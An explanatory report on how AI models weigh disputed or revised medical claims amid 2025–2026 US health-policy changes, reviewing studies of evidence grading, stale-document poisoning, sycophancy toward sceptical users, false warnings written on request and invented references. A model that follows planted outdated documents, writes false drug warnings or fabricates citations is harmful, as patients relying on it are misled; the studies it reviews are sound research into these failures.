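By July 2026 YouTube's medical misinformation policy relied on local health authorities but still barred the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. These two positions came to conflict in the United States when federal health officials began to suggest that vaccines might cause autism. A language model can reasonably follow health authorities while they agree and change their advice only when the evidence changes. But in 2025 and 2026 American officials adopted several claims that most of their predecessors had rejected or resisted, and some of these claims had much better evidence than others.

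### Acetaminophen and autism

On 22 September 2025, President Trump told pregnant women to avoid acetaminophen, the painkiller sold as Tylenol and also called paracetamol, because of a supposed link with autism. The FDA announced a label change the same day, but it told doctors in a letter that "a causal relationship has not been established" and that some studies contradicted the link.

Officials relied heavily on a review published that August, which covered 46 studies of acetaminophen in pregnancy and children's development. Twenty-seven found more problems after exposure, though only eight of the 46 concerned autism. One of the reviewers, the Harvard dean Andrea Baccarelli, had been a paid expert witness for families suing over the drug, and a federal judge had excluded Baccarelli's testimony in 2023.

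The best evidence against a causal link between acetaminophen in pregnancy and autism was a 2024 Swedish study of 2.48 million children. Children whose mothers had taken the drug were 5% more likely to be diagnosed with autism. But women take it for fever, infection and pain, and those who take it may differ genetically from those who don't. The researchers therefore compared siblings whose mother had taken the drug in one pregnancy but not in another. The difference disappeared, with a relative risk of 0.98 (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

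The Swedish study has a weakness too. Its records showed acetaminophen use in only about 7% of pregnancies, although around half of pregnant women surveyed elsewhere take it. Many mothers in the "unexposed" group had probably taken some, which would hide part of any real effect. The sibling comparison is still better evidence than a count of positive studies, because 27 studies that fail to separate the drug's effects from those of the illness it treats can all be wrong in the same direction.

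Within days, the European Medicines Agency, the British regulator and the World Health Organization said the evidence did not establish a link, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists continued to recommend the drug. Health Secretary Kennedy soon acknowledged that nobody had proved the drug causes autism, according to the technology blog Techdirt. The blog reported in July 2026 that another study had found no causal link.

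The advice to avoid acetaminophen also did not account for what women would take instead. A high fever can endanger a pregnancy, and the FDA advises against ibuprofen and similar painkillers from about the twentieth week. A pregnant woman with a fever therefore has no good substitute, so the probability of harm would have to be fairly high to justify going without acetaminophen.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

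On 19 November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The agency had previously said that studies had found no connection. It now objected to the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, arguing that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism", and accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. A spokesman for Kennedy's department said the change reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science", but Axios (2025), citing the Washington Post, reported that the agency's career scientists had not been consulted.

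The CDC had a narrow point, because in 2012 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, judged that there was too little evidence to say whether the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine causes autism. Researchers have studied the MMR vaccine far more than some other childhood vaccines.

But a study can only limit how large an effect could be, not rule one out entirely. In the Danish study of 657,461 children, about 1% had autism, and the confidence interval for MMR ran from 15% fewer cases to 2% more. The upper limit would mean about two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated children. A Danish study of 1.2 million children, published in July 2025, found that those who had received more aluminium, an ingredient of several infant vaccines, were no more likely to develop autism or other neurodevelopmental disorders.

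"Not ruled out" is not a good reason to withdraw a reassurance, because by that standard officials could never say that a medicine doesn't cause a particular harm. When official advice changes, a model should therefore check what new evidence came with the change. The CDC produced no new study that found a link.

Scientists, doctors and parents reacted angrily to the CDC's new autism guidance, and many feared a wider attack on childhood vaccination, according to Allen's *New Autism Guidance on CDC Website Angers Health Experts*. The Autism Science Foundation's Alycia Halladay told CNN (2025) that Britain, Canada, Mexico and European countries still said vaccines do not cause autism. In December 2025 a World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies from the previous 15 years and reached the same conclusion.

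American officials have not changed their position. In August 2026 Kennedy made false, misleading or baseless claims about autism, vaccines and acetaminophen in a television interview, according to *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, 2026). The idea that vaccines cause autism now has official support in the United States, but it is still medical dissent because it contradicts most specialists and almost every other regulator.

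### The childhood vaccine schedule

In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. That December the new members voted to stop recommending that every baby get the hepatitis B vaccine at birth, and to leave the decision to parents and doctors when the mother had tested negative. On 5 January 2026 the CDC reduced from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommended vaccinating every child. Vaccines against the others, including flu and rotavirus, remained available for children at higher risk or after a discussion with a doctor.

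Officials correctly argued that the United States recommended more vaccines than other rich countries, and pointed in particular to Denmark, which does not give every newborn the hepatitis B vaccine. But Denmark screens nearly all pregnant women for the virus and can follow up those who carry it. Some American mothers are never tested, and the birth dose protects babies whose mothers' infections were missed. A baby infected at birth has about a 90% chance of lifelong infection.

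The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule in January, which stayed close to the old federal one. West Coast states also opposed the federal changes, according to a KFF Health News headline listed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Kennedy's supporters criticize the academy for accepting donations from vaccine makers. The donations are a reason to check its evidence, but European governments also recommend MMR, and they don't have that financial motive because they pay for their own vaccines.

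After courts blocked the changes to the childhood vaccine schedule, Trump signed an executive order on 10 August 2026 saying that children should get fewer vaccines (Stein, 2026, *Trump and RFK Jr. try again to upend vaccines for kids*). The order also called for splitting the MMR vaccine into three shots and pressured states to weaken their vaccine requirements (Mosbergen, 2026, *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*). Decades of research had found the combined vaccine safe and effective (Mogensen, *Trump issues executive order aimed at rewriting childhood vaccine schedule*). The separate vaccines were unavailable in the United States, where Merck had stopped making them by 2009, so a parent who waited for them would have left a child unprotected against measles.

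A vaccine schedule depends partly on judgments about costs, local diseases and how well a health system follows up patients, so two countries can agree on every fact and still recommend different vaccines. When a user asks whether a baby needs the hepatitis B vaccine at birth, a model can explain who recommends it and why, and that Denmark's choice depends on Danish screening. It shouldn't treat a shorter schedule in one country as evidence that the omitted vaccines are dangerous.

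### Boxed warnings on menopausal hormones

The case for one of the changes was much stronger. On 10 November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from hormone treatments for menopause. It kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining on estrogen-only products that act throughout the body. The agency approved the first revised labels in February 2026.

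The old warnings were based on the Women's Health Initiative, a set of large American trials. In 2002 its investigators reported that women taking estrogen with a progestin had more breast cancers, heart attacks, strokes and lung clots than those on placebo. There were about seven or eight extra cases of each per 10,000 women a year. But the participants' average age was 63, and most women who seek treatment for hot flushes are around 50. Later analyses suggested that the balance of benefit and risk was better for women who started before 60 or within ten years of menopause.

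The boxed warning was hardest to defend on low-dose vaginal estrogen, because very little of the hormone reaches the bloodstream. Gynaecologists had asked the FDA for years to remove that warning, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists welcomed the agency's decision to do so.

Officials then overstated the benefits, saying that hormone treatment begun early might cut heart disease by as much as half. Observational studies had suggested similar protection in the 1990s, when many doctors prescribed hormones to prevent heart attacks, but the 2002 trial found no such benefit. Women who choose hormones tend to be richer and healthier than those who don't, which can make hormones look protective, so a model should be wary of the new figure too. Critics also complained that the FDA had consulted a panel of mostly supporters of hormone treatment instead of holding a normal advisory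 committee meeting.

A model that decided after the CDC's rewrite to disregard all American health agencies would therefore have been wrong about vaginal estrogen. The same department, under the same secretary, made both changes nine days apart. The vaginal estrogen change had two decades of evidence behind it, while the CDC's rewrite had no new evidence.

### America.gov and Kennedy's second opinion

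The US government has built a chatbot, America.gov, that follows official sources by design. It launched on 29 September 2026 and draws on more than 29,000 of these sources, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok helped to power the chatbot.

The America.gov chatbot soon contradicted the president. Trump had said in August that the country required "72 jabs" for children, but Legum found that the chatbot said the CDC issues guidance for clinicians and does not require 72 shots. *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (ABC News, 2026) reports that it also attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions. A chatbot confined to official sources can still contradict the people in charge, because those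 sources include decades of statistics and reports that no recent appointee has rewritten.

The government's AI chatbot is a weaker check on Kennedy because its health answers cite agencies he runs, as Gounder, a physician and epidemiologist at CBS News, noted in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. She asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and it got some right and others wrong. Her test can expose particular errors but is too small to measure how often they happen. By the rule of three, even a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%.

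A chatbot limited to government pages will repeat any errors in them. Even an accurate summary of the CDC's rewritten page would misinform the user about autism. If the chatbot also finds an older federal document that says the opposite, it needs a way to choose between them other than official status, which both have.

America.gov changed some of its answers within hours. ABC News reported that during the launch event, the chatbot began to decline questions about the 2020 election that it had answered earlier. Legum found that it stopped answering a question about grocery prices that afternoon and was answering such questions again by evening. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that it refused to discuss election fraud the next day, and that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The government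 could change answers about health just as quickly, and users would have no easy way to tell.

On the day of the launch, Kennedy told a conference that patients could get a second opinion from AI that was "much better informed than any doctor in the country". *Whopper of the Week* (2026), an article by Defend Public Health, a group that opposes him, reports his argument that AI can read a thousand-page medical record and a doctor with six minutes per patient can't. He also said AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" and from officials who tell them to trust the experts.

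Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist, replied that AI gathers the medical literature, so "what you're actually getting is medical expertise". Kennedy's department answered that Emanuel had described only one narrow use, and that patients could use AI to question their own health data and compare it with the evidence. *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026) reported the exchange.

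Kennedy was right that people can use a model to check what officials say, but as health secretary he is now one of those officials. He gave the example of a vaccine that people are told will stop transmission, and suggested that AI might say it doesn't. A good answer about COVID-19 vaccines would be that they reduced transmission for a while but did not reliably stop it. A good answer about measles would be that vaccination prevents nearly all transmission, and that large studies have found no link between MMR and autism. A second opinion from a model is useful to patients only if they get it whether or not the health secretary agrees.

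### What developers tell their models

AI companies' published rules for their models differ in how much they require the models to defer to official bodies. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is the most explicit. Under it, Claude should have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even when that is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Claude may therefore disagree with the CDC about autism, but it may also disagree with the World Health Organization, so the rule protects users only if Claude weighs evidence well.

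OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for ChatGPT, puts more weight on sources. Under it, models should focus on factual accuracy and, where views differ, describe the significant ones fairly, paying particular attention to those that reliable sources support. This guards against false balance, or presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as if the evidence for them were comparable. But the model has to decide which sources are reliable, and until November 2025 a national health agency would have been near the top of most lists of such sources.

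Under its charter, Apertus, an open model that Swiss public institutions released in September 2025, should avoid spreading misinformation. How well such a rule works depends on what counts as misinformation. If the term covers whatever officials reject, the rule could have suppressed the true warning about Pandemrix and narcolepsy, as YouTube's rule might have. If it covers only claims that the best available evidence shows to be false, the model could have called that warning unproven and still rejected the claim that vaccines cause autism.

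An executive order of July 2025 requires language models bought by US federal agencies to be truthful and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by 11 March 2026. These rules don't directly govern commercial chatbots' answers to ordinary users.

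The order doesn't make an agency's own statements the standard of truth, so an agency and its vendor could both cite it in a dispute. Suppose a model sold to the health department says that vaccines do not cause autism. An official could object that the model has failed to acknowledge uncertainty, and the vendor could reply that the model has been truthful.

### Three policies for one disputed claim

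A model has three main options when official sources conflict. It can defer to the user's national regulator, defer to several independent bodies when they agree, or weigh the evidence itself. The table shows what it would have said under each option about acetaminophen a week after Trump's announcement, and about rofecoxib in mid-2002.

| Policy | Acetaminophen and autism, late September 2025 | Rofecoxib and heart attacks, mid-2002 |
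|---|---|---|
| Defer to the national regulator | In the US, use less of it, although causation is unproven; in Europe, use it when needed | One trial found more heart attacks; their meaning is unclear; take care with heart disease |
| Defer to independent bodies that agree | No good evidence that it causes autism | No agreed answer yet |
| Weigh the evidence directly | Probably doesn't cause autism; a very small effect remains possible | Probably harmful at high doses; unsettled at standard doses |

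The first policy gives pregnant women in the United States and Canada different answers about the same pill, although its effect on a fetus is the same in both countries. It also needs a rule for when a regulator's own statements conflict. On 22 September 2025, a model that followed the FDA's letter would have said that causation was unproven, while one that followed the president, who was standing beside the FDA's commissioner, would have told women not to take the drug.

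Deferring to the national regulator has advantages. The regulator sees confidential trial data, and it is the right authority on what it has approved and what the label says. The policy is also predictable, and it keeps a model from reasoning its way to an eccentric theory.

Deferring to independent bodies worked well for acetaminophen, because several agencies and medical societies had examined the claim and rejected it. As with individual experts, their agreement is much weaker evidence if they all relied on the same review.

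This policy works best for old claims that many people have studied, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. It can fail badly on new claims if the model counts an agency's silence as agreement. Most agencies have no position on most new warnings, so a model should count only agencies that have published an assessment.

Weighing the evidence directly gives the most informative answer about acetaminophen, because it explains why the studies' results differ. But it is also the easiest policy to get wrong. A model that decided by counting positive studies would have supported the president's position, 27 to 19, and a user who supplied only those 27 could have pushed it further that way.

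### Rofecoxib in 2002

For the first three months of 2002, rofecoxib's American label did not mention the extra heart attacks found in a trial, so a model that relied on the label would have left them out. On 11 April the FDA added the trial result to the label's precautions, which rank below warnings. The new text described the significance of the findings as unknown, urged caution in patients with a history of heart disease, and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose.

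A model that also read the FDA's other documents would have done better. The agency had posted the full count of heart attacks in February 2001, and in its September 2001 letter it accused Merck of playing them down. A regulator's reviewers often say more in their technical reviews than the agency puts on the label after negotiating with the manufacturer, so a model that defers to a regulator should also read its reviews.

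Other authorities added little. Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence advised against routine use of COX-2 inhibitors in July 2001, but did so without finding that they caused heart attacks. European regulators began a review of the class in July 2002 and did not finish it until late 2003. A model that waited for independent bodies to agree would have given no warning for most of the time when one could have helped.

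Weighing the evidence would have given the most useful answer, though an imperfect one. By the end of 2002, some studies had found that naproxen did little or nothing to protect the heart, which undermined Merck's explanation. That October, a study of patients in Tennessee's Medicaid programme found about 1.7 times as much serious heart disease in people taking more than 25 mg of rofecoxib a day, but no increase at lower doses.

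A model could then have told a user on 50 mg that rofecoxib probably raised the risk of a heart attack and that they should ask soon about changing treatment. It would have given a weaker warning to someone on 25 mg. That would have been too reassuring, because APPROVe, the trial that ended the drug's sale in 2004, found harm at that dose.

The three policies work better together than alone. The model should weigh the evidence first and then compare its conclusion with those of bodies that have assessed the claim. If it disagrees with all of them, it is more likely to be wrong than they are, so it should lower its confidence and look for what it has missed. If they disagree with one another, it should find out whether they disagree about the facts or only about what to recommend. When an agency reverses its advice, the model should look for the new data behind the reversal before changing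 its own answer.

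## How current models handle disputed and revised medical claims

To weigh evidence for itself, a model has to tell strong evidence from weak and recognize when new evidence has overturned old advice. Researchers tested both abilities in 2025 and 2026, along with how models respond to users who doubt the accepted view. Most of these experiments can show that a model accepts false claims too easily, but hardly any can show that it dismisses true ones.

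### Judging the strength of evidence

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 models to grade the evidence behind short medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. All were open models, which anyone can download and inspect. Six gave no usable grades because they graded nearly every claim the same or ignored the instructions. Among the rest, the median model chose the right grade 22% of the time, slightly worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. Showing the models eight graded examples first made no real difference.

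Tayebi Arasteh then tested whether the grades could be predicted from each model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads a claim. Tayebi Arasteh recorded the activations at the end of every claim and fitted a probe, a simple formula for predicting something from those numbers, to about 14,400 claims with known grades. When tested on 3,093 other claims, the median probe predicted the right grade for 47% of them.

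Tayebi Arasteh's own checks suggest that the probes may have picked up the wording of the claims, rather than information about the strength of the evidence that the models had but left out of their answers. Given one claim with a certain grade and one without it, a program that only counted words and letter sequences picked the right one about 79% of the time on average, compared with 72% for the median probe. When a probe was trained on claims graded under two systems and tested on claims from a third, its score on this measure fell to 52%, barely better than chance.

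The signal therefore came largely from the words in the claims. Reports of single trials use different vocabulary from recommendations for public health programmes, and the two tend to have different grades. A formula can predict grades from that difference without any information about what makes evidence strong. The probes' readings also agreed somewhat across models, so agreement among several models can come from shared surface cues. The 47% is lower than the 48.5% that answering "low" every time would have scored, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade.

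The answer key may also have made the models look worse than they are. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 came from a database of randomized trials. Tayebi Arasteh ranked those trials by their estimated risk of bias and graded roughly the best quarter moderate, the middle half low and the worst quarter very low. The models saw a sentence about a trial's findings but not its methods, so they had little chance of guessing where the trial ranked.

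About three quarters of the claims graded "high" came from Herrera-Perez and colleagues' list of medical reversals. For these claims, the grade described how strong the evidence had seemed before a trial overturned the practice, so a model that knew about the reversal and called the evidence weak would have lost a mark.

Users shouldn't rely on a bare evidence grade from one of these models. The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether a model can judge a study whose methods it can read, and it included no commercial models.

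### When an old document overturns a right answer

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer. This can fill gaps in a model's training, but the search may also return outdated advice. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, 87 of them medical. For example, doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally.

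The researchers first asked each model a question without any documents. If it gave the current answer, they asked again with one outdated document and checked whether the answer became wrong. In the June 2026 test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without documents, and 74 of those answers became wrong when it was given an outdated document. In law, 12 of 46 correct answers became wrong.

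Each "document" was a single line with a year and a recommended approach. In the main version of the test, the line began "Most current retrieved documentation", and the prompt told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. A model that gave the outdated answer under those conditions was following instructions. Ahmed and colleagues don't say which wording GPT-5.5 received, so 74 out of 83 is a poor guide to what happens in an ordinary search.

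They varied the wording with two smaller models, which gives a better idea of how much the instructions matter.

| How the prompt presented the outdated document | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain label, no instruction | 30% of right answers overturned | 37% |
| "Most current" label, no instruction | 34% | 61% |
| Plain label, instruction to follow it | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current" label, instruction to follow it | 66% | 76% |

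Even with a plain label and no instruction, the outdated line overturned about a third of the right answers.

When the document was current, the models nearly always used it, with four of the six answering all 87 medical questions correctly and the other two answering 86. The prompt told them to follow the document here too, which explains part of this success. However, they were bad at recognizing when a document no longer applied.

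Giving models dates helped surprisingly little. For 50 of the reversals, the researchers showed models the same old advice twice, once with a date before the change and once with a date after it. Two large models, with about 70 billion parameters each, relied on the old advice only 12 to 14 percentage points less often when the date was after the change. When the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, which old web pages often don't do, one model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and the other in at least 47.

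Recognizing outdated advice did not reliably stop a model from following it. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also mislabelled 39 of the 87 current ones. In a separate test, with instructions to follow the document, it repeated the outdated recommendation in 32 of 53 cases.

This weakness can lead a model to miss a real drug risk or warn of a false one. A model that found only rofecoxib's label from early 2002 would have missed the heart attack risk, and one that found the 2020 Lancet paper on hydroxychloroquine but not its retraction would have raised a false alarm about deaths.

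Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking newer documents higher in the search results. This reduced the share of overturned answers by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but put an outdated document first every time when they were wrong. Even with accurate dates, the same rule would rank the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism above the sounder one it replaced. A chatbot limited to official pages, such as America.gov, has the same problem.

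### What models remember by themselves

A model that isn't given documents depends on what it learned in training. Ahmed and colleagues tested twelve models on questions about 33 medical reversals that were several years old and 87 more recent ones. The models answered 88% to 100% of the older questions correctly, but only 61% to 90% of the recent ones. GPT-4o scored 76% on the recent questions and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%. The two sets contained different questions, so the recent ones may simply have been harder.

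*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on a larger set of 512 questions on which Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, had changed its verdict. In 2011, for instance, Cochrane found too little good evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevented repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 it had concluded that the drugs may help a little. The models had to answer each question with "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and they gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time.

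GPT-4o gave the outdated verdict 39% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 41%, somewhat worse than the one-third expected from picking among the three verdicts at random. Two other models did slightly better than random. A model that always answered "not enough information" would have given the outdated verdict 46% of the time. The experiment shows that these models had a poor grasp of the questions, but it is only modest evidence that they had memorized the old verdicts.

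Stronger evidence comes from the training data of OLMo 2, one of the eight models, which its developers published. Vladika and colleagues found that older Cochrane reviews appeared in it more often than newer ones. Other writers have had more time to cite and repeat the older conclusions. A model trained on such text will usually have seen more support for established advice than for the finding that overturned it.

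### Applying only part of a change

A model may apply only part of a guideline change even when it is given the new guideline. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, built a test called ChronoEvo from 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and asked them to write an updated recommendation. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and covered the change in full.

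| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Covered it in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma 27B, a medical model | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of the 14 models, but about one in 12 of its answers was clinically wrong. GPT-5 helped build the test and may have scored another OpenAI model too high.

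An incomplete answer may leave out only a minor detail, so it is not always wrong. Two clinicians checked 300 answers and judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically incorrect. The clinicians were somewhat stricter than GPT-5: they rated 52% of the answers complete, while GPT-5 rated 57% complete.

Qwen3 4B kept outdated content in 3% of its answers when the new guideline added a recommendation, compared with about 11% when the guideline changed how strong or certain a recommendation was and 9% to 11% when it changed which patients the recommendation covered.

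Drug warnings often change in these harder ways. The advice on rofecoxib's 2002 label, for example, applied to patients with heart disease and long-term users of the high dose. A model that left out either group could mislead some patients while seeming up to date.

Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3 4B to give the new evidence priority. This cut the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share that covered the change in full rose only slightly, from 58.5% to 59.3%. Their study tested only guidelines, so it is unclear whether models handle regulators' safety announcements any better.

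### False evidence and false warnings

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle documents that are false rather than outdated. It took 203 questions about real clinical trials and replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a dangerous substance. A model might therefore read a trial report in which patients took mustard gas or received a SIM card. Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to answer that the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or that the effect was "uncertain".

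The models often answered "uncertain" without the trial reports, but mostly answered as if the treatment were real when given them. Even when told to be sceptical, every model chose "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. When the treatment was a dangerous substance, up to 80% of the models' written reasoning showed no sign that anything was wrong.

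The test is harsh in one respect, because the models were asked what the studies showed, and a model that reported the fake findings was answering literally, as a person might on a reading test. A doctor would still have warned against taking mustard gas.

Real fraud is harder to spot than a SIM card in a drug trial. The suspect Egyptian trial of ivermectin, for example, looked ordinary enough that researchers included it in pooled analyses. A model that overlooks the SIM card is unlikely to notice fabricated results for a plausible drug.

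Models will also write false warnings on request. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, asked models to tell people that a common drug had new side effects and that they should take another drug instead. Both were the same medicine, one under its brand name and the other under its generic name. The models did not reliably refuse, even when they could match the two names and so had the knowledge to recognise the warning as false.

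In a 2026 benchmark of susceptibility to medical misinformation, published in The Lancet Digital Health, models accepted fabricated medical advice more readily when it appeared in a realistic hospital note than in a social media post. This is reasonable up to a point, since hospital notes are usually more reliable. But anyone can copy the style of a hospital note, just as a false claim can appear in a leading journal.

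### How models answer doubters

A common worry about language models is sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear. A sycophantic model might give a falsely balanced answer when a user sounds doubtful about vaccines. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this using 135,000 answers from three small open models to questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution. Each question had neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical and strongly sceptical versions. Cheon measured how often the answers used phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged, or presented two sides as equal.

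On climate change, none of the models shifted toward false balance when a single question sounded sceptical. Llama 3.1 8B became more assertive, with its rate of consensus-asserting phrases rising from 0.066 for the neutral version to 0.185 for the strongly sceptical one. The rate rose less for Qwen2.5 7B and hardly changed for Mistral 7B. An independent judge compared pairs of Llama's answers and found the answer to the sceptic more assertive in 64% of pairs.

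The evidence about climate change was the same in every version of the question, so the model was reacting to the user's tone. A sceptical tone has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because people express doubt about true and false claims alike, so it should not change the model's confidence. A new study or a detailed case report should change it, if the evidence is good.

A model can reasonably give a doubter a fuller explanation, and it may need to correct a specific mistake, but it shouldn't become more certain merely because someone disagrees. If a model in early 2001 had responded to doubts about medicines as Llama did to doubts about climate change, it might have reassured a person who said "I don't trust this painkiller" about rofecoxib more firmly than one who asked neutrally. Cheon's experiment could not detect this problem, because the consensus was right on all three topics.

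Under strong scepticism, Llama's rebuttals of climate myths became stronger, but its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker, with the rate of phrases asserting a consensus falling by 0.050. The fall is small, and a count of phrases doesn't measure whether the answers became less accurate. Qwen's answers changed in much the same way on both topics, so the weakening on vaccines is not a general feature of language models.

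Longer conversations showed changes that single questions had not. After five increasingly sceptical messages about climate change, Llama stated basic facts less firmly but rejected myths more firmly. Cheon used fairly few questions for this part, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Cheon also used probes to test whether the models' activations differed between neutral and strongly sceptical questions. The probes separated the two perfectly in Llama and Qwen, but with only 72% accuracy in Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. Cheon concluded that Mistral was steady by accident, because its activations barely reflected the user's doubt.

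Ignoring the user's tone is still the right response for calibration, whatever causes a model to do so. But Mistral's steadiness did not last in the longer conversations, where it too became more assertive.

### Leading questions and newer chatbots

Commercial chatbots gave many poor answers when researchers deliberately led them towards misinformation. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a summary from the study's publisher, BMJ Group, reports that 30% of the 250 answers were somewhat problematic and 20% highly so. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed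 without professional guidance.

The researchers paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, but the summary gives no separate count of it, so the 50% is not a rate of false balance. The researchers also acknowledged that it is not the rate for ordinary questions. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers, perhaps because they left more room for a chatbot to add bad suggestions.

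The summary also attributes 29 highly problematic answers to Grok, which would leave only about 21 for the other four chatbots together. That is hard to reconcile with the summary's statement that quality did not differ significantly among the five. The 29 may include answers that were only somewhat problematic.

The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. One possible reason is that the models could learn from many careful rebuttals of vaccine myths. If so, the vaccine results don't show that the models would handle a new drug warning well, because nobody has yet written a good assessment of it. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions and usually answered confidently, with few caveats.

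Newer chatbots have done better in some tests, though mostly on undisputed subjects. A November 2026 study, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, checked 11 answers about a wrist injury from each of four chatbots. It found no inaccurate answers from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, four each from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and no potentially harmful answers from any of them. Eleven answers are too few to show that a chatbot is reliable, since one that got all 11 right could still have an error rate of up to about 24%.

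Newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, published in August 2026, tested answers about a common skin condition. The share of invented references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided the problem partly by giving no specific references for 70% of the questions. Invented references make a disputed warning harder to check and can make a weak claim look well supported.

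### Chatbot use and belief in vaccine myths

KFF (2026), an American health research organization, surveyed 2,480 adults in May 2026. About two thirds had heard the claim that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, about the same share as in 2023. KFF's *Poll* (2026), the accompanying news release, reports that people who used AI chatbots or social media for health information at least once a week were more likely than others to believe, or lean towards believing, several vaccine myths.

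AInauten's *Frequent AI chatbot users more likely to believe anti-vaccine myths, poll finds* reports that the link between chatbot use and these beliefs remained after KFF accounted for age, education, race and political party. But other factors might lead a person both to doubt vaccines and to consult a chatbot. KFF also found that people without a trusted health care provider were more likely to endorse the myths, and these people have a reason to look for advice elsewhere.

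An invented example shows how misleading the link between chatbot use and being misinformed could be. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people distrust doctors, and half of them believe a vaccine myth, compared with a fifth of the 700 who trust doctors. Half of the distrustful group use chatbots every week, compared with a tenth of the trusting group. If the chatbots give good answers and reduce belief in the myth by two percentage points among the users in each group, about 38% of chatbot users would believe it, compared with 26% of everyone else. A survey would find that chatbot users were more misinformed, even though the chatbots had reduced their belief in the myth.

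The poll results are equally consistent with chatbots spreading myths. To find out which is happening, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, then compare their beliefs.

### Too credulous or too dismissive?

In the experiments, models both accepted false claims and rejected true ones, often because they relied heavily on the text they were given. A fake trial report led them to accept a worthless treatment, and an outdated guideline led them to reject a newer finding that they had correctly reported a moment earlier. Without such text, they were also worse on recent reversals than on old ones, so they would sometimes have supported advice that doctors had already abandoned.

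Researchers have much better evidence that models accept false claims than that they dismiss true ones, because of how the studies choose the right answers. A model that rejected every claim until officials accepted it would do very well in Cheon's experiment, where the consensus was always right, and on Tiller and colleagues' questions, which they built around common misinformation. If it kept up with official announcements, it would also do well on the guideline changes that Zeng and colleagues collected. But early in 1961, it would have told patients that thalidomide did not damage nerves.

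Ahmed and colleagues' test with current documents comes closest to measuring wrongful dismissal. When given the current document, models corrected 97% to 100% of the medical answers they had gotten wrong without it. This suggests that a model will usually report a new risk once it has read the regulator's announcement. By then, however, the warning is no longer medical dissent. The harder cases come earlier, when a few case reports or one worrying trial contradict the label.

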